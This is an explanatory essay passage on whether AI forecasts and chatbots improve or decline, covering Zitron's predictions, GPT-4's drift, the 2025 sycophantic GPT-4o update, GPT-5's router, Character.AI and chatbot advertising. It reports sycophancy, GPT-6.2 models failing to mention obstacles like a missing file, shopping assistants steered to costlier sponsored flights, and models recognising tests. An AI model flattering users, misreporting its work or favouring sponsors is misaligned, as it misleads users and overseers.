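Ed Zitron mistakenly treated flaws like these as a limit on the whole technology. In the summer of 2024 he wrote that generative AI was peaking, if it hadn't already peaked, and "cannot do much more than it is currently doing". According to The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026), progress was faster by almost every measure from 2024 to 2026 than in the two years before, and the cost of getting answers as good as GPT-4's fell to about a thousandth of what it had been at that model's release.

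According to Luu, Zitron argued in 2024 that hallucination was about as low as it would ever get, so AI's performance was stuck too. But performance could improve even if hallucination didn't fall. Luu noted that same year that a programmer could get halfway decent code by running a model in a loop until the code compiled and passed its tests. The loop would catch many of the errors even if the model kept hallucinating. This works much better for code than for a fact such as a tax rate, because there is no similar test to run on the answer.

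Zitron also made claims about past progress. In December 2024 he said generative AI's products had effectively been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 he said models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". Luu allows for some exaggeration but points out that such statements together imply almost no improvement since the end of 2023.

Luu's 2026 review also covers Zitron's business predictions. To avoid picking only the worst ones, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list, without specifying right or wrong ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. Luu excluded predictions that ChatGPT had misread, that nobody could test, or that were bound to come true. According to Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the review covered 26 predictions and found all but one wrong. Tsai (2026), in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions*, quotes two of the entries. Zitron thought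 it implausible that the coding company Cursor could sell for as much as $10 billion, but it sold for $60 billion. He also expected the AI bubble to burst no later than the second quarter of 2026.

The review is openly hostile, and Luu wrote it alone on four hours of sleep. Luu says they have no strong view for or against AI progress, and no financial stake beyond index funds and a few early-stage investments with little in AI. Luu expected the review to contain errors, and corrected one after a reader pointed out that a prediction Luu had scored as being about GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5.

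What Luu left out matters more. Zitron had predicted that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu didn't count this, because a company that spends more than it earns can hardly do anything else. That seems fair, but counting such safe predictions would have improved Zitron's score. Several of the failed predictions are also about how companies would fare, which is only loosely connected to whether models improve.

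Zitron doesn't seem to have answered Luu directly, but he had already conceded a mistake about timing. In a June podcast interview, *Ed Zitron Unfiltered on OpenAI, Anthropic* (Newcomer, 2026), he says of the bubble, "I definitely flubbed how quickly it would end". He also says that he stopped calling the peak in early 2025, then names the AI companies' stock-market flotations as the top when the host presses him. Heer recounts in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* that when Vanity Fair asked Zitron about his wrong predictions, he replied that he had learned a lot in two years.

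Zitron (2026), in *The AI Hater's Manifesto*, published in August shortly before Luu's review, comes close to answering the saying directly. When people tell him to imagine what AI could do in a year, he replies that he has, and the answer was "the same thing, I guess?" Yet he grants that models can do more than they used to. His main complaints there are that nobody can trust them to get things right every time, and that the industry has spent more than a trillion dollars to get this far. Those are stronger objections than the claim that progress had stopped. A commenter whom Tsai quotes defends Zitron on similar grounds, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic may never earn enough to cover their commitments because customers can move much of their work to cheaper open-weights models. That could be true however good the models get.

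Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian and writer, had believed Zitron. In 2024 he had laughed at ChatGPT's failure to count the r's in "strawberry", and he thought that young researchers who worried about rogue AI were wasting their talent. In his essay of 11 November 2026, he wrote that the machines kept learning things they were never supposed to be able to learn. ChatGPT now counted the r's without trouble, and OpenAI had published more than 700 papers with solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics. He went back to the sceptics' forecasts and decided that the sceptics had been wrong about "pretty much everything".

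Bregman now trusts the people who expected rapid progress and feared it. His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and do tasks on their own, and hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots. Both predictions came true. But one sceptic's failures don't show that the optimists or the people who fear AI are right in general. When Luu reviewed the forecasts of well-known futurists in 2022, they had mostly been wrong too. Ray Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86 per cent accuracy, but by Luu's count he scored 7 per cent on the same predictions. Kurzweil had also said in 2001 that people would have unlimited lifespans by 2011. Kokotajlo has done far better so far, though Bregman chose him as an example in 2026, when anyone could see which forecasts had come true.

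## Has AI ever got worse?

While frontier models were improving, many people complained that the chatbots they used were getting worse, and sometimes they were right. A company can change a product overnight to save money, to avoid a lawsuit or by mistake, while its researchers train a better model.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

By the summer of 2023, many regular users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse since its release in March. That July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to prove them right. OpenAI offered dated copies of its models, so the researchers could put the same questions to the March and June versions. They asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and told the model to work step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 per cent in March to 2.4 per cent in June, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 to 86.8 per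 cent.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 per cent. For *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Even when a model listed the possible factors, it usually gave an answer without dividing by any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4 had never really been able to do the task and had only switched from one guess to the other.

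They explained this by distinguishing capability from behaviour. A model gets its capabilities from pre-training, a long and expensive stage that the company doesn't repeat. Fine-tuning is cheaper and happens regularly. It shapes how the model responds and can bring out or suppress a capability. Behaviour can therefore change a lot in three months while capability stays about the same.

Chen and colleagues later revised their test to use 1,000 numbers, half of them composite, and GPT-4's score still fell, from 84.0 per cent in March to 51.1 per cent in June. A model that always answered "composite" would get about the June score. The March score is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's account. If the March version still got 97.6 per cent of the primes right, it must also have got about 70 per cent of the composites right, which it couldn't have done by always guessing "prime".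 The choice of composites may explain the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30 so that a model couldn't use shortcuts such as checking the last digit, whereas an ordinary selection would include plenty of even numbers. GPT-4 may therefore really have got worse at recognising easy composites.

The study's other results were mixed. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran exactly as submitted fell from 52 to 10 per cent, apparently because the June version put extra formatting marks around the code. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct. On a set of grid puzzles, GPT-4 improved slightly. It also became harder to trick into answering dangerous questions. One popular trick worked 78 per cent of the time in March and 31 per cent in June.

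A change in behaviour can do as much damage as a loss of ability. If a firm's software ran GPT-4's code directly, the extra marks would have broken it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that users would find little comfort in hearing that the model still has the ability. Willison (2023) suspected that people were mostly noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. But he also asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed "in completely undocumented and mysterious ways" every few months.

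### The flattering update

ChatGPT got worse in April 2025, as OpenAI admitted. On the 25th, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's main models, that made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday the 27th. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

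The fault came from an attempt to please users. In one stage of training, OpenAI scores the model's responses on several measures, called reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early view was that the new signal and several other changes, which had each looked useful alone, had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

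OpenAI's usual tests missed the sycophancy because none of them measured it. The update scored well, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the scores. The company has since promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

### GPT-5's automatic switch

That August, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and annoyed many of its most devoted customers. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that paying users had until then picked a model from a menu that Altman called a "very confusing mess". GPT-5 replaced the menu with a router, software that chose between cheap, quick models and slower, stronger ones. OpenAI also removed older models that some people had come to treat as friends, therapists or romantic partners.

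Even Mollick warned that GPT-5 might give people something worse than the older product had. He complained that anyone who didn't pay for the stronger versions, and know to select them, would "sometimes get one of the worst AIs available", perhaps in the middle of a conversation that had begun with the best. Willison (2025), who quoted the remark, noted Mollick's evidence that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5 first at its "high" setting but below GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, at its "minimal" setting. In a longer version of the complaint, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Mollick found that GPT-5 treated one of his harder problems as easy about two-thirds of the time.

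Mowshowitz points out that the router helped users who had never noticed the menu, because they would now get the stronger reasoning model when their question needed it. OpenAI soon reported that it had fixed faults in the router, and it brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

In December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to the reasoning models for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that these users got GPT-5.2 Instant by default. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* partly blames users' habit of expecting faster answers to be better. A free user with a hard question could easily have got a worse answer in January than in November, even though OpenAI's best model had improved in between.

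### Character.AI's unhappy users

Character.AI let people create and chat with virtual characters, and many used it for companionship, romance or role-play. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes hundreds of angry posts about changes to the app. The company had tightened the limits on free use, filled the app with ads, promoted a video feature over ordinary chat, and replaced several popular models with a set called PipSqueak 2. One user told 404 Media that the new model felt "lobotomized". The model often narrated what a character was doing but took little part in the dialogue.

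According to 404 Media, Character.AI made the changes because chatbots are expensive to run and the company was under legal pressure. Families of users who had killed themselves were suing it. Pennsylvania was also suing, because some of the company's characters had claimed to be licensed medical professionals. The company also added content filters and age checks.

Angry Reddit threads don't show what the average user thought, and nobody seems to have tested the old and new models side by side. The filters also differ from the ads, because a parent might think a chatbot that refuses to play a doctor is a better product, even if the person chatting with it disagrees. But the complaint about PipSqueak 2 is that the company replaced models people liked with one they liked less. Users couldn't keep the old models because they ran on the company's computers.

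### A cleverer model that reports less

The GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026, are a milder and more recent example, in which the models themselves improved in some ways and got worse in others. GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol did about as well as the previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers and users intend. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two of the tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

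Suppose a manager asks for a summary of the year's sales and the file for March is missing. A weaker model that writes a clumsy summary but mentions the gap may be more useful than a stronger one that writes an excellent summary of eleven months and presents it as twelve. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, greatly reduce these omissions, so how often users of the same model see the fault may depend on the product. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that where test scores stayed level, safety is losing ground, because models are getting better at recognising tests and are taking on harder work.

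Users were lukewarm too. A Chinese report on the launch, 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), says that Mollick found Astra unstable and odd, and that it was OpenAI's first frontier release since GPT-4.5 in which he saw no clear progress. Yet Astra had a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-2. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Altman called the new models very smart but conceded that OpenAI had more work to do on making them "nice to work with".

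### Will advertising spoil chatbots?

Most of these declines were accidental or came with some improvement elsewhere. Rufus Rock, a researcher who has studied how Amazon directs shoppers' attention, expects a decline that companies choose and have no reason to reverse. In *Are LLMs the Best That They Will Ever Be?*, Rock argues that today's chatbots may be the best people will ever use, even if the technology keeps improving.

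Rock starts with the time he asked ChatGPT to find a candle that smelled of something between a pine forest and an old bookshop. It gave him five good suggestions, and he bought one. He thinks this worked so well because ChatGPT's recommendations didn't yet have to make money. But AI companies were losing money, and their investors would eventually want a return. The obvious way to get it was to sell advertisers a place in the results, as Amazon and Google already did.

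His research on Amazon with Mariana Mazzucato and others found that about a quarter of the products on the first page of search results were ads, and half of those ads repeated a product already in the ordinary results on that page. The ads that people clicked most were often 17 per cent more expensive than the ordinary results and a third less relevant. Amazon has said that people click 14 times on average before they buy. Rock thinks the company has little reason to shorten the search, since every extra click is another chance to show an ad. The writer Cory Doctorow uses the word "enshittification" for this pattern, in which a platform first serves its users well and then makes itself worse to keep more of the value.

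Rock also describes how recommendations can get worse without any ads in the chatbot. ChatGPT could suggest a good candle because buyers had discussed candles honestly in online forums. Sellers are now filling those forums with AI-written praise, and a chatbot that learns from them will repeat it.

Rock was right that ads were coming. In February 2026, OpenAI started testing them in the United States on adults using the free or Go versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company labels the ads, keeps them separate from the answers and doesn't let them influence what the answers recommend. Free users can turn the ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used ChatGPT ads,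 according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. That month OpenAI also introduced picture ads, which can appear while a user waits for ChatGPT to generate an image.

It is harder to tell whether the answers have changed. The marketing-software company SE Ranking looked at which ads appeared with which questions, and MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* reports that about one ad in seven had nothing to do with the question. Irrelevant ads clutter the page but are easy to ignore. Rock fears that advertisers will influence the answer itself. ChatGPT cited the advertiser as a source in only 3.63 per cent of cases, against 11.53 per cent for Google's AI Mode. This is mildly reassuring, but an answer can favour a company without citing it. A proper check would compare ChatGPT's recommendations before and after the ads arrived.

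Models can do what Rock fears. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on an experiment in which 23 frontier models acted as shopping assistants, with instructions that gently steered them towards sponsored flights. Most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The follow-up found that when the user added a short request, such as asking for the options in a table, the two OpenAI models stopped recommending the sponsored flight altogether, and ten open models recommended it about 47 times less often on average. But a user has to suspect something before asking for a table, and according to *Ads for Agents* (2026), people often fail to recognise ads inside chatbot answers.

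### What protects users?

People who find that ads have spoiled one chatbot can move to another. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compared the companies' stated policies in May. It lists Anthropic's Claude as ad-free and reports no official sign of paid ads inside several others, including Grok and DeepSeek. Switching takes a few minutes, so OpenAI has a strong reason to keep its answers honest.

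Competition works less well if users don't mind the ads or don't notice the bias. The consultancy Forrester polled 409 people who use AI to answer questions, and 83 per cent said they would stay on free versions that carried ads, while only 6 per cent planned to pay instead. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* predicts that Anthropic will probably accept ads eventually. But the poll covered visible ads, and people might react more angrily if they learned that a company had paid to change an answer.

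Open weights offer firmer protection. In February 2026, OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, as Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) had reported it would, and users who loved the model could not prevent it. Anyone who has downloaded a model can keep using it for as long as they have a computer that runs it, and no company can add ads to it or replace it with a cheaper one. A version of the saying is close to guaranteed for that person, because they never have to use anything worse than the model they already have.

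But a downloaded model doesn't learn by itself. The accountant who keeps one from 2026 will have to give it the tax rates for 2028. Its faults also remain. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out after the GPT-4o episode that if the flattering version had been an open model, OpenAI couldn't have recalled it.

Falling costs ease the pressure that Rock describes. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an answer that costs a company a dollar today will cost about 8 cents in a year and just over half a cent in two. Some costs have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.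 A company can therefore afford to keep offering last year's quality for free, and if it makes its product worse, a rival can match the old version cheaply.

The estimate is for a fixed level of quality, but many people want the best model available, which can still be expensive. In November 2026, 极客公园 reported that Claude Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task on Artificial Analysis's tests, while GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $4. Low costs also don't remove the temptation to sell ads. Amazon spends very little to show somebody a page of candles, but it still makes more than $60 billion a year from advertising.
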